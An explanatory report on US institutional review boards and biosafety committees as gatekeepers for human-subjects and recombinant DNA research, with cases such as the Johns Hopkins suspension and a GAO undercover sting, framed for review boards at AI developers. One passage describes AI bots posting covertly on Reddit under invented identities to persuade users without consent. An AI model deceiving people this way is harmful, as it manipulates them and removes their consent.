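# Institutional review boards and biosafety committees as research gatekeepers, and what their record means for review boards at AI developers

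## What are institutional review boards and biosafety committees?

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that, where US federal rules apply, must approve research with human subjects before it starts. An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews an institution's work with engineered genetic material and, often, other biological hazards. Federal agencies wrote the rules for both kinds of committee, but the committee, rather than a federal official, usually decides whether a study may begin. Its members often work for the same university or hospital as the researchers they review.

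This arrangement can be called delegated gatekeeping, because the government requires approval but leaves the decision to a non-government committee. People have long asked whether a committee so close to the researchers can hold back their work in medicine and biology, and more recently have asked the same about companies that train AI models.

The United States has about 2,300 IRBs, run by about 1,800 organizations, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Most are at universities. Hospitals, research foundations, businesses and government agencies such as the Department of Veterans Affairs run others. Independent IRBs, which belong to no institution that conducts or sponsors research, review a growing share of drug trials. Most other countries have some equivalent, often called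 a research ethics committee or research ethics board.

### How the two systems arose

The IRB requirement followed the exposure of a syphilis study. The US Public Health Service began the study with the Tuskegee Institute in 1932 to record the natural course of the disease. It enrolled hundreds of African American men, some with syphilis and some without. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the researchers did not offer it to the infected men until the Associated Press reported on the men's mistreatment in 1972.

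Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which required any organization that applied to the federal health department for money for biomedical or behavioral research on people to set up an IRB. The act also created a national commission to work out the ethical principles behind such research, and the commission's Belmont Report of 1979 named respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Respect for persons mostly means getting informed consent, and beneficence mostly means weighing a study's risks against its benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burden of research, so researchers should not keep recruiting the same people because they are easy to find or persuade.

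In 1991 the health department and other agencies adopted the Common Rule, a shared regulation influenced by the Belmont Report. Nineteen other departments and agencies now follow some version of it, according to GAO. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) enforces it for research that the health department supports. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, no matter who pays for them. A surgeon testing a new technique with private money may fall outside both sets of rules.

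Biosafety committees grew out of fear of a harm that had not happened. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut genes from one species and insert them into the cells of another, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Much of the work used *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and some of the scientists feared that an altered strain might escape with new virulence or resistance to antibiotics. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, published a letter urging all scientists in the field not to begin two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium.

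About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975 and concluded that most recombinant DNA research could go ahead behind suitable barriers. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the research, turned that broad advice into detailed rules, the NIH Guidelines, which it released on June 23, 1976. The rules applied at once to NIH's own laboratories, grantees and contractors, and NIH (1976) described them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations.

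In *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983), NIH official Bernard Talbot described how the guidelines worked. They prohibited some experiments and set required levels of physical and biological containment for each of the others. Physical containment ranged from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists reach into airtight cabinets through glove ports. Biological containment meant using microbes too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A committee at each university handled part of the oversight. Most universities already had a committee overseeing other laboratory hazards.

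### Who sits on them, and what they must find

Both committees need at least five members. For an IRB, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) also requires at least one member whose main concerns are scientific, one whose main concerns are not, and one who has no other tie to the institution, either personally or through close family. The same person can fill the last two roles, so a board of five may have only one outsider. The FDA's membership rule, also in the Code, sets the same minimum for boards that review drug trials.

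Biosafety committees must have more outside members than institutional review boards. NIH's current guidelines (2024) require two members from outside the institution, such as a local public health official, to represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. Talbot noted that the original rules lacked this requirement and that the December 1978 revision added it.

Neither set of rules requires an outside member to be present at meetings. An IRB needs a majority of its members present, including at least one nonscientist. NIH's *FAQs About IBC Meetings and Minutes* only recommend that at least one outside member attend biosafety committee meetings. Both sets of rules bar members from reviewing projects in which they have a personal stake, though they may answer the committee's questions.

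An IRB can approve a study only if it finds that the study meets every requirement on a set list. The design must be sound and must not expose people to unnecessary risk. Any remaining risk must be reasonable in relation to the benefits to subjects, if any, and the importance of the knowledge sought. Subjects must be chosen equitably. They must also give informed consent, documented in writing, unless the rules allow a waiver. Where appropriate, the plan must provide for safety monitoring and privacy. The study also needs extra safeguards if its subjects are likely to be vulnerable to pressure, as children and prisoners are.

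Under the Common Rule, an IRB weighing a study's risks should not count the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research," such as effects on public policy. So an IRB exists to protect the people in the study. If a study is safe for them but its results could be dangerous if misused, the board should not refuse it for that reason.

An IBC is concerned with what might escape from the laboratory. Its members must assess for themselves what containment the guidelines require for the proposed work, then judge the facilities, the procedures and the training of the people involved. Together they need enough expertise to identify risks to public health or the environment. Unlike an IRB, an IBC is not required to weigh risk against the value of the knowledge, and it approves work that conforms to the guidelines.

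### A drug trial before an IRB

Suppose a company has a new drug for high blood pressure, and a doctor at a university hospital agrees to test it on volunteers. The company applies to the FDA to use the unapproved drug in people. The doctor sends the hospital's IRB the protocol, or written plan of the study, and related documents such as the consent form that volunteers will sign.

Some research is exempt from IRB review, and OHRP recommends that someone other than the investigator decide whether a study qualifies. Anonymous surveys and taste tests of wholesome food usually qualify, as do most studies of ordinary teaching methods, but trials of new drugs do not.

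Certain studies of minimal risk qualify for a faster process called expedited review. Minimal risk means risk no greater than that of daily life or a routine medical examination. The chair or another experienced member can approve such a study or ask for changes without a meeting, but only the full board can reject it. The doctor can't use expedited review either, because a trial of an investigational drug must go before a convened meeting, as GAO explains.

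At the meeting, the members discuss the protocol and can call in outside specialists, who may advise but not vote. They can approve the study, require changes or disapprove it, and approval needs a majority of the members present. In a case like this, they might want more frequent blood tests in the first weeks or a plainer description of the side effects in the consent form. The board sends the doctor its decision in writing. If it disapproves the study, it must give its reasons and let the doctor respond in person or in writing. The minutes must record the vote and the reasons for any required changes.

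Once the board approves the trial, the doctor can start enrolling volunteers but must report unanticipated problems that put people at risk. The doctor must also get approval before changing the protocol, unless the change is necessary to remove an immediate hazard. The board must review the trial at least once a year, and more often if the risk warrants it, in a process known as continuing review. It can suspend or withdraw its approval if the doctor ignores its conditions or if volunteers suffer unexpected serious harm.

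If the trial had run at twenty hospitals with money from the health department, one board would normally have reviewed it for all of them. This single IRB arrangement became mandatory for such research in 2020.

### A genetic engineering experiment before an IBC

A microbiologist who wants to put a new gene into a disease-causing bacterium files a shorter document. In it, the microbiologist describes the source and nature of the inserted DNA, the organism that will receive it, the vector that will carry it, any protein the work is meant to produce, and the containment the laboratory will use. For a bacterium in the second-lowest of NIH's four risk groups, the containment will usually be Biosafety Level 2, the second of four levels.

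The committee independently checks that choice, reviews the laboratory and its staff, and tells the scientist the result. An experiment of this type cannot begin until the committee approves it. Some riskier experiments also need NIH's agreement, while many safer ones need only a notice to the committee or no review. If the guidelines do not explicitly cover an experiment, the committee cannot authorize it until NIH has decided what containment it needs.

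Afterwards the committee reviews the institution's work periodically, adopts plans for spills, and reports significant accidents or violations to NIH within 30 days. NIH sets no minimum number of meetings. Institutions must post the minutes of meetings held since June 2025 on a public website, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. In August 2026 the agency published a draft policy that would replace the guidelines.

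### Why governments left the decision to committees

The draft environmental impact statement in NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976) listed several alternatives, including refusing to fund any recombinant DNA work, having NIH consider each project individually before funding it, and having the federal government regulate all such research.

One argument for local committees is that they know the institution and its community. The Common Rule requires an IRB to be able to judge a study against the institution's commitments and resources as well as the law, and to be sensitive to community attitudes. An IBC has to assess a particular laboratory and the people who work in it, which would be hard for federal officials in Washington to do.

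The arrangement also saves the government money, though it is harder to show that this was a motive. More than 21,000 registered clinical studies were recruiting subjects in the United States in October 2022. A federal office would need many panels to review them all and re-review many of them each year. Instead, the committees' members and staff do that work, and most of them are paid by someone other than the government.

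The evidence is clearest on scientists' acceptance, at least for biosafety. Donald Fredrickson, then the NIH director, insisted on guidelines instead of binding regulation. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, scientists accustomed to running their own research found guidelines easier to accept, and NIH could revise them quickly as the science advanced. Fear of losing NIH funding would help ensure compliance. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that the agency paying for most of this research should not also regulate it.

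Fredrickson also feared a patchwork of local bans, and had some reason to. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to the higher-containment experiments at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied the matter. The board's members included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business, and none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA when they started. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH Guidelines with a few additions. Talbot counted 16 bills on the subject in Congress in 1977, and none reached the floor of either chamber.

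NIH transferred responsibility to local committees gradually. Fredrickson preferred central decisions by expert panels, and the guidelines shifted interpretation and enforcement to researchers' home institutions only with the revision that took effect in January 1979. By then, experiments with *E. coli* had produced no harmful effects. A year later, NIH stopped requiring many scientists who used *E. coli* K-12, the laboratory strain in about 80 percent of recombinant DNA studies, to send it the details of their experiments. They needed only to notify the local committee (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Biosafety committees thus gained responsibility as evidence built up that the most common experiments were safe. Congress, by contrast, required IRBs in 1974, five years before the commission finished writing down the principles the boards were supposed to apply.

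## What gives a local committee the power to stop research?

An IRB's power comes from rules that make its approval a condition for things researchers and companies want, mainly federal money and permission to sell a drug or medical device. An IRB cannot fine a scientist or lock a laboratory, but where those rules apply, it has gating authority, meaning the power to keep a project from starting or continuing until the reviewer approves it.

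### The power to refuse and suspend

Section 46.109 of the Common Rule gives an IRB authority to approve a study, require changes before approving it, or disapprove it. Section 46.103 requires the institution to certify to the agency supporting the research that an IRB has reviewed and approved the study. Under the same section, "under no condition" may the work begin before the agency has that certification, according to the *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) from HHS, the federal health department.

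Under section 46.112, university officials can turn down a study that the IRB has approved, but they cannot approve one that it has not, even if the trial would bring in a large grant. A study therefore needs the agreement of both the committee and the institution. The funding agency can also stop it, because it evaluates the risks itself before deciding whether to pay.

Section 46.113 gives an IRB the power to suspend or terminate approval once research has begun. The IRB must state its reasons and promptly report the decision to the researcher, the institution's officials and the head of the funding agency. An IRB can also observe the research and the consent process, or send someone else to do so, rather than rely entirely on what researchers tell it.

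The head of a federal agency can waive parts of the Common Rule for particular research if the procedures used instead are consistent with the Belmont Report's principles. The agency must normally give OHRP advance notice and publish the waiver.

The FDA's rules, in part 56 of title 21, are nearly the same. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) bars a trial that needs the FDA's permission from starting until an IRB has approved it, and requires continuing review after that. Section 56.109 gives the IRB the same choice of approving a study, requiring changes or refusing it. Under section 56.112 of the current Code of Federal Regulations, the institution's officials again may not approve research that the IRB has not approved. Section 56.113 covers suspension.

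A federally funded trial of a new drug may have to satisfy both sets of rules. Congress told HHS to harmonize them as far as possible, and the FDA proposed changes in September 2022 but had not finalized them by April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026).

HHS may also revise the Common Rule itself. The department's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* lists possible revisions such as clearer terms, wider exemptions for some low-risk research and more flexible review of trivial changes to protocols. These revisions would reduce the work that reaches an IRB, but none would let officials override an IRB's refusal. HHS had not published a proposal as of September 20, 2026, according to *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026).

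### Funding and product approval

A committee's power to refuse depends largely on a penalty for ignoring it, which under the Common Rule is mainly the loss of federal money. An institution that wants federal support for human-subjects research must first give the government an assurance, a written promise that it will follow the rules. The government can restrict an assurance or attach conditions to it. Without an assurance, the institution cannot receive federal support for any study that needs IRB approval.

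Agencies can also act against a single project. Under section 46.122, nobody may spend federal funds on human-subjects research that does not meet the Common Rule's requirements. Under section 46.123, an agency can suspend or end its support for a project if the institution has materially failed to comply. The agency can also count past failures against later applications, including those by the scientists in charge and those in research that no federal rule covered. A scientist who mistreats volunteers in a privately funded study could therefore be denied a federal grant years later.

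An assurance can cover an entire university or several hospitals, so one laboratory's violation can threaten the grants of people who had nothing to do with it. That gives a dean a strong reason to support the IRB even when its decision is unpopular.

Researchers sometimes do human-subjects work without the required IRB review or approval. HHS lists letters about such violations that OHRP sent to Boston University Medical Center in 2013, East Tennessee State University twice in 2014, the University of Texas at San Antonio in 2016 and Bloomsburg University of Pennsylvania in 2020. The list can't show how common these violations are, partly because federal officials rarely inspect IRBs.

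This penalty works only on institutions that want federal money, and only some of their research is federally funded. Many universities nonetheless apply the Common Rule to all their human-subjects research, according to Social Science Space's *On the Ethics of Facebook and Drawing the Right Conclusions* (2014). Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Organization Policy on HRPP Assurance of Compliance with DHHS Policy* (2025) applies the HHS regulations to all federally funded research but makes only a general commitment to protect participants in other research. When a university goes further than the law requires, its IRB's authority over the additional research comes from university policy, which the university can change.

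A drug company may not need federal grants, but it does need the FDA's permission to market a drug. Under section 56.103, when a company applies for that permission, or for permission to do further research, the FDA may refuse to consider data from a trial that an IRB did not approve and keep under review. A company that skipped the IRB could spend years on a trial and then be unable to use the results to get its drug approved. The FDA could still accept the data, but few companies would want to risk a refusal.

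A biosafety committee's power to stop research depends on NIH funding. If an institution receives any NIH support for research with engineered genetic material, the NIH Guidelines apply to all such research there, including projects NIH doesn't fund. If the institution violates them, NIH can cut off funds for the project and for similar work there, and can require the institution to get NIH approval before starting such projects. A company that takes no NIH money can follow the guidelines voluntarily, but NIH has no funding to withhold if it violates them. A separate 2026 federal policy on high-risk biology has its own penalties.

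### The suspension at Johns Hopkins

In the summer of 2001, OHRP used an assurance to halt federally supported human research at Johns Hopkins, one of the country's leading medical centers. Researchers there had given Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer in an asthma study, hexamethonium to inhale, though the FDA had not approved the drug for inhalation. She died on June 2, CBS News reported.

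OHRP staff and outside consultants visited Hopkins from July 16 to 18. They interviewed 21 IRB members, looked at the files of more than 60 protocols and listened to recordings of two meetings. In a letter dated July 19, the Office for Human Research Protections (2001) reported that the boards had neither presented nor discussed most protocols individually at a full meeting. The hexamethonium study was among those that missed this required review. The medical school's boards had no minutes yet for 18 of their last 21 meetings.

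The same letter suspended the assurance that covered the medical school, the nursing school, Johns Hopkins Hospital and four other institutions. All their federally supported research on human subjects had to stop immediately, except where continuing was in the best interests of people already enrolled. They could enroll new subjects only in extraordinary cases that OHRP approved in advance. PBS's *Research Halt* reported that the order affected 2,400 experiments with 15,000 patients and volunteers, and temporarily cost the institutions $300 million in federal funding.

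The total suspension lasted three days. On July 21, Hopkins sent OHRP a plan for fixing the problems, and OHRP restored the assurance the next day with restrictions. Studies could resume at once if they had qualified for expedited review and an IRB had properly approved them. Others could resume if the minutes showed that a full board had discussed and approved them within the past year. The rest had to wait for an IRB to review them at a meeting.

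Hopkins also had to send monthly progress reports and retrain its IRB members, staff and researchers. It agreed to add another IRB. Hopkins disputed the finding that its boards had not properly reviewed studies at their meetings, saying that a subcommittee had identified the issues beforehand. The Office for Human Research Protections replied that Hopkins had used the subcommittee to preempt review by the full board for most projects.

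OHRP lifted the last restriction on the medical school 13 months after the suspension. By then the school had gone from two boards to four, added staff and adopted new procedures for meetings (Office for Human Research Protections, 2002).

The penalty clearly put pressure on Hopkins, which produced a plan within two days of losing its assurance. But a federal office imposed it, and only after Roche's death. The local IRB had full legal power to refuse the hexamethonium study and had approved it. OHRP already had the boards' written procedures and a report that Hopkins had sent in December 2000, but it did not learn that most studies were missing full review until its staff went to Baltimore.

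The suspension may also have encouraged the boards to hurry, because thousands of patients and many scientists were waiting for them to review the suspended studies again. On July 23 one board approved cancer trials without an oncologist present, although the chair said, "I wish we had an oncologist here." The next day a member of a medical school board called a consent form inaccurate but thought it was "not worth holding up the study to fix it." The Office for Human Research Protections quoted both remarks in an October letter asking Hopkins for an explanation, though the office praised the reviews by the board at the Bayview Medical Center, which had approved the hexamethonium study.

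### Where the power is missing

Facebook did not need anyone's approval for its emotional contagion experiment. The company changed the news feeds of about 689,000 users so that some saw fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones, then examined the words in those users' own posts. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, people who saw fewer negative posts used slightly more positive words and slightly fewer negative ones. Facebook and academic researchers published the results in June 2014.

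The experiment resembled research that IRBs exist to review. The Common Rule's definition of an intervention includes manipulating a person's environment for research purposes, which fairly describes altering a news feed. But the rule did not apply because Facebook was a private company using its own money. Facebook also was not testing a drug or medical device that would need the FDA's approval.

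Jeffrey Hancock, a co-author of the Facebook study, was a professor at Cornell University, which had an IRB. He had helped with the initial discussions, the analysis of the results and the paper. According to the university's statement, reproduced in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review*, the IRB concluded that he was not directly engaged in human research, because Facebook had conducted the experiment independently and he had access only to the results. It therefore decided that no review was necessary.

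Cornell's decision attracted much of the criticism, but a different decision might not have changed much. If the IRB had claimed authority over Hancock's part and refused to approve it, Cornell could have kept Hancock off the project, but Facebook's own staff could still have run the experiment. The main consequences came after publication. Critics objected that users had agreed only to Facebook's ordinary terms of service and that nobody outside the company had meaningfully reviewed the study's ethics, and the journal published an expression of concern.

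At the University of Zurich, by contrast, an ethics committee reviewed an experiment in advance and had serious reservations, but could only give advice. In April 2024, researchers sent the committee a project on whether AI could reduce polarization in political discussions. One of its four studies would use AI agents in online forums, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

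The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging." It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The university later said that such assessments are "not legally binding," as quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. A university spokesperson told Ho (2025) that the researchers were responsible for carrying out the project and publishing the results.

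The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025, against Reddit's rules and without users' consent, according to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). AI bots posted more than a thousand comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The bots' invented identities included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counselor and a Black opponent of the Black Lives Matter movement, as 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* described.

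The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. The university gave the principal investigator a warning but stood by its approval of the study, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Calling the outcome an approval obscures the committee's role, because the researchers could ignore the committee's advice about Reddit's rules and still describe the study as approved.

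An American IRB might have let the experiment go ahead too. It can waive informed consent if a study poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver would not harm subjects' rights and welfare, and the research could not practicably be done without it. The researchers could have argued that Reddit users would behave differently if they knew they were talking to a bot. But if the Common Rule had applied and the IRB had made compliance with Reddit's rules a condition of approval, that condition would have been binding, and the IRB could have suspended the study when the researchers broke it.

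### Five conditions of gating authority

A committee needs five things to be able to stop a project in practice. If any of them is missing, it may be unable to refuse a project, or its refusal may have no effect. A committee that has all five may still approve everything it receives.

1. Submission must be compulsory. A federally funded scientist must send a study to an IRB unless it is exempt or the agency has waived the rule, while Facebook could simply run its experiment. It also matters who decides whether a project needs review. If researchers can make that decision for themselves, they can avoid the reviewer by describing the work as something else, which is one reason to follow OHRP's advice and have another person decide on exemptions.

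2. A refusal must bind management. Section 46.112 prevents a university's leaders from approving a study that the IRB has turned down. The same has to be true of required changes, since a reviewer may prefer to approve a project with conditions. The Zurich committee asked for sensible changes, but the researchers did not have to make them.

3. Bypassing the reviewer must carry a penalty, and the penalty has to affect something the organization wants. Universities want grants and drug companies want to sell their products. It also helps if the government can punish a violation without halting everything. The Hopkins suspension was so broad that OHRP had to make exceptions for patients from the beginning, whereas the FDA can reject the data from a single trial.

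4. The reviewer's pay and tenure must not depend on approval. This is the condition that the Common Rule does least to secure. Section 46.107 keeps members out of reviews in which they have a personal stake, but most of them may work for the institution whose research they judge, and the rule does not guarantee that they will keep their seats or jobs after an unpopular refusal. Even the narrower ban can fail, as OHRP found at Hopkins, where some members had taken part in reviewing studies despite a conflict of interest.

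5. The reviewer must see the information it needs. An IRB has to find that a study's risks are reasonable, which it can't do properly if it doesn't know what they are. Before approving the hexamethonium study, the Hopkins board neither received nor requested any information on how toxic the inhaled drug was in animals. Nor did it know that the researchers would use a chemical labeled for laboratory use only. The first volunteer then had a cough and shortness of breath for eight days, but the researchers did not promptly report it and gave the drug to others before the symptoms had cleared. The board therefore had no chance to suspend the study over those symptoms before Roche, the third volunteer, inhaled the drug. Reviewers also have to insist on seeing what they need. Five days after the federal suspension, an investigator told one of the Hopkins boards, "you don't have the whole protocol,"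 and the board approved the study anyway.

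## Do review boards refuse or change risky studies, or approve whatever they are sent?

Boards rarely refuse a study outright. They ask for changes to a large share of the studies they review, but there is little evidence on whether those changes make dangerous research safer. In a 2011 systematic review of 43 empirical studies of American IRBs, Abbott and Grady found plenty of research on how long boards take and how much their decisions vary, but no study that measured how well boards protect people. A later paper, *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, found that about half the publications it covered dealt with boards' structures and procedures, and a quarter with the outcomes of their reviews.

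### How often boards refuse or ask for changes

Some of the best recent figures come from England, where a public body, the Health Research Authority, runs the committees that review health research. Its *Annual report research ethics committees RECs England* shows that in the year to March 2024, 70 percent of applications reviewed at a full meeting, excluding drug trials, first received a "provisional opinion", meaning the committee wanted ethical problems fixed, or more information, before it would decide. Drug trials that need changes also start with a provisional opinion. Of the 608 that did, the committees later approved 574 (94 percent) and refused 27 (4 percent). They refused only three of the 84 earliest-stage trials in that group.

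The American figures are older. The National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations* summarizes a 1969 survey of 300 biomedical boards, in which 34 percent had never changed or rejected a project. By 1974–75, once federal law required IRBs, boards at 61 institutions were changing, or requesting more information about, half of the projects they reviewed. A study published in 1984 found that one teaching hospital's board rejected none of 168 new protocols in a year, though it deferred 13.

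Researchers elsewhere have found similar patterns. The table below uses figures from *The activity of French Research Ethics Committees and characteristics of biomedical research*, *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* for a tropical medicine faculty in Thailand, *Ethical standards for medical research in the Israeli military*, *Characterization of Factors Predicting a Favorable Opinion of Research Applications* for the Spanish region of La Rioja, and *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)*.

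| Place and years | Sample | Refused | Changes or further review |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1994 | 1,143 protocols, 25 committees | 16 (1%) | 69% of the 976 protocols analyzed |
| Thailand, 2010–2013 | One faculty's committee | 2% of clinical studies, 1% of others | 85% of clinical studies and 98% of others approved with revisions |
| Israeli military, 2013–2015 | 329 proposals, one board | 19 (6%) | 44% of approved proposals |
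| La Rioja, Spain, 2019–2020 | 125 applications, one committee | 9 (7%) at first review | 48% |
| Kyrgyzstan, 2018–2022 | 138 applications, one committee | None | 45% |

These figures are only roughly comparable, because some describe first decisions and others final ones. One exception is the board studied in *Latent variable modeling and its implications for institutional review board review*, where 56 of 215 proposals were not approved over five years. Those proposals went through more rounds of revision than the approved ones, so some may have failed because the board and the researchers couldn't agree on changes.

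The high rate of changes isn't proof of careful review either, because a requested change can be trivial. In the 1974–75 study, the largest share of changes concerned consent forms and procedures, but the researchers found no significant difference in average readability or completeness between the original consent forms and the modified ones. The Thai committee went further into the substance of the research, commenting on the methods of more than 90 percent of clinical studies.

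The time members spend on each study also varies. In *Human Subjects Research* (2009), GAO investigator Gregory Kutz recalled GAO's 1996 finding that some IRBs spent only one or two minutes on each review, often mostly on the consent form. English committee members gave more than 75,000 unpaid hours in 2024, according to the Health Research Authority's *Performance report 2024-25*. The committees reviewed roughly 9,400 applications and amendments in the year to March 2024, which works out to about eight hours of members' combined time for each. A new drug trial presumably takes far more time than a small amendment.

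### What members discuss

Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues (2012), in *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule?*, recorded 20 IRB meetings at 10 leading American medical centers between 2006 and 2009. They checked the reviews of 104 protocols against the criteria the Common Rule requires a board to apply. They also read each application, and did not fault a board for skipping a criterion that was irrelevant or that the application already addressed adequately.

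Even by that lenient test, the boards failed to compare risks with benefits in 52 of the 91 reviews that called for it, or 57 percent. They did not discuss the fair selection of subjects in 60 percent of the relevant reviews, or safety monitoring in 54 percent. They less often left out privacy (25 percent), reducing risk (21 percent) and protecting vulnerable subjects (13 percent). The boards discussed consent in 102 of the 104 reviews, and questioned it or asked for changes to it in 92.

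Critics have sometimes overstated these results. The boards discussed the protection of vulnerable people in 48 of the 55 reviews where it was needed, but *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* lists it among the subjects they rarely discussed, and cites the results as evidence of a deeply flawed system. Lidz had a higher opinion of the boards. "They're thoughtful, they're serious," he said of the discussions in Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*, though he added that they sometimes didn't cover everything. He suggested that staff could check matters such as privacy against a list, which would leave members more time for safety and risk.

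A member may also weigh a risk while reading the protocol at home and see no need to raise it at the meeting. The board then relies heavily on whoever did the reading. Many boards assign each protocol to one or two primary reviewers, who study it closely and present it to the others. *The Silent Majority* (Candilis, Lidz and colleagues, 2012), a study of boards at eight major medical centers, found that these reviewers and the chair contributed substantially to the discussion, while the other members contributed little. It concluded that smaller boards might work equally well. A board of fifteen may therefore offer little more protection than the two or three members who do most of the talking.

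### The 2009 undercover test

From January 2008 to March 2009, GAO ran an undercover test of what happens when a board relies on a careless reviewer. The House Energy and Commerce Committee had asked for the test. It had been investigating IRBs since 2007, after learning that an independent board had let a study of the antibiotic Ketek continue without examining reports of fraud.

GAO investigators sent three independent IRBs a fake protocol for testing Adhesiabloc, a gel they had invented, on women after surgery. They also invented a company, Device Med-Systems, with a mailbox for an office, and a researcher with a forged medical license. The protocol called for pouring a liter of the gel into the patient's abdomen, supposedly to help her heal. The investigators left parts of the protocol vague and based it on a high-risk study of a real product that the FDA had withdrawn after deaths and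 infections, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012).

Two of the boards, Argus IRB in Arizona and Fox IRB in Illinois, rejected the protocol. One asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in it, and the other wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would record the incisions. A manager at one board called the protocol "junk," and a member of the other said it was the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board." Even so, neither board questioned the researcher's forged credentials.

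Coast IRB, a company in Colorado Springs, approved the study by seven votes to none. It asked for only minor edits, such as rewording the consent form for a fifth-grade reading level. The investigators had falsely told Coast that the FDA had already cleared the gel for sale, and the board accepted this as a reason not to assess the risk further. A search of the FDA's public database would have found no such clearance. A doctor on the board wondered whether the claim was true, but nobody asked the FDA, and he told the other members that he would recommend approval either way. The minutes described the gel as "probably very safe." The chair voted for the study on the doctor's recommendation without having read the full protocol.

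Coast usually voted within 48 hours of receiving a protocol, and it sent potential customers a coupon for a free review. How far fees influence such decisions is a separate question. Coast was an established board that more than 70 research organizations had named in their assurances to the government. Major drug companies had used it, and it said it had overseen thousands of trials.

Meanwhile, GAO set up its own fake IRB, Maryland House, whose president was a three-legged dog named Trooper. It advertised "Fast Approval!" Five real companies inquired, and a sixth sent in documents seeking approval to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery. A research coordinator at the sixth company said the low price and quick turnaround had attracted them. Because the trial was privately funded and involved no FDA-regulated product, the fake board could have authorized the new site without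 registering with a federal agency. GAO told the company it could not take the work and destroyed the documents.

GAO registered Maryland House with HHS anyway, using an online form. It then obtained an assurance for the fake device company, with the fake board listed as its reviewer. OHRP had halted research at Johns Hopkins by suspending its assurance, so an assurance can be a powerful tool once an institution has something to lose, but it did very little to check who entered the system. Kutz reported that three employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 assurance applications a month, and that HHS did not check whether the information was true. Officials expected anyone who lied to be caught later, when they applied for federal money. But one of the boards that rejected the gel said the assurance number on the company's website had made the company seem more credible.

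Coast discovered the deception only when the House committee asked for its files, about five months after the vote. Its staff then determined within a few hours that the study was fake. Its chief executive, Daniel Dueber, called the operation illegal entrapment, and the company said that no patient in a trial it reviewed had ever suffered serious physical harm, as BioWorld reported. But within days of the hearing, Dueber promised twelve reforms, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Coast IRB Heeds Call of Congress and Pledges Comprehensive Reforms* (2009).

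The reforms came too late to save the company. The FDA found that Coast had broken several rules in approving the fake study, and in April 2009 Coast agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and to halt enrollment in those under way (Koustas, 2009, *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors*). It then announced that it would close once other boards had taken over its studies (Relias Media, *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*). From July 2009, boards that review FDA-regulated research had to register with HHS. This would not have stopped Maryland House, which had already registered. According to GAO, OHRP also added a notice to its website that registration does not mean OHRP has evaluated a board's competence.

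The test doesn't show how many boards are like Coast, since GAO approached only three and chose them because they seemed to ask for less paperwork than others. Kutz told the hearing that he could not say whether the failures were isolated. But a board that major companies trusted approved a dangerous study without looking at any evidence that it was safe, and checked only when a congressional inquiry forced it to.

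### Why a low refusal rate proves little

Coast's refusal rate alone would not have identified it as a careless board, because careful boards also refuse few studies. Researchers often abandon a weak plan before anyone formally rejects it. In France in 1994, 48 protocols were withdrawn before approval, three times as many as were rejected. At the American teaching hospital, researchers resubmitted nine of the 13 deferred protocols and won approval, but dropped the other four. The Israeli military's preparatory stage screened out 13 proposals before its board voted. Some researchers presumably never submit ideas they expect the board to dislike.

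Boards also bargain with researchers, who would usually rather accept extra blood tests or a lower dose than lose the study. A board can therefore get the protection it wants without refusing the study. If these changes make a dangerous protocol safe, the study still appears in the statistics as an approval.

A board's refusal rate can reveal little about its judgment. Suppose two hypothetical boards each review 1,000 protocols, of which 20 are so dangerous or badly designed that no board should approve them. Each board refuses 20, but one could have refused all the bad protocols and the other none of them.

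| Invented example | Board A | Board B |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Protocols refused | 20 (2%) | 20 (2%) |
| Unacceptable protocols refused | 18 | 2 |
| Acceptable protocols refused | 2 | 18 |
| Unacceptable protocols approved | 2 | 18 |

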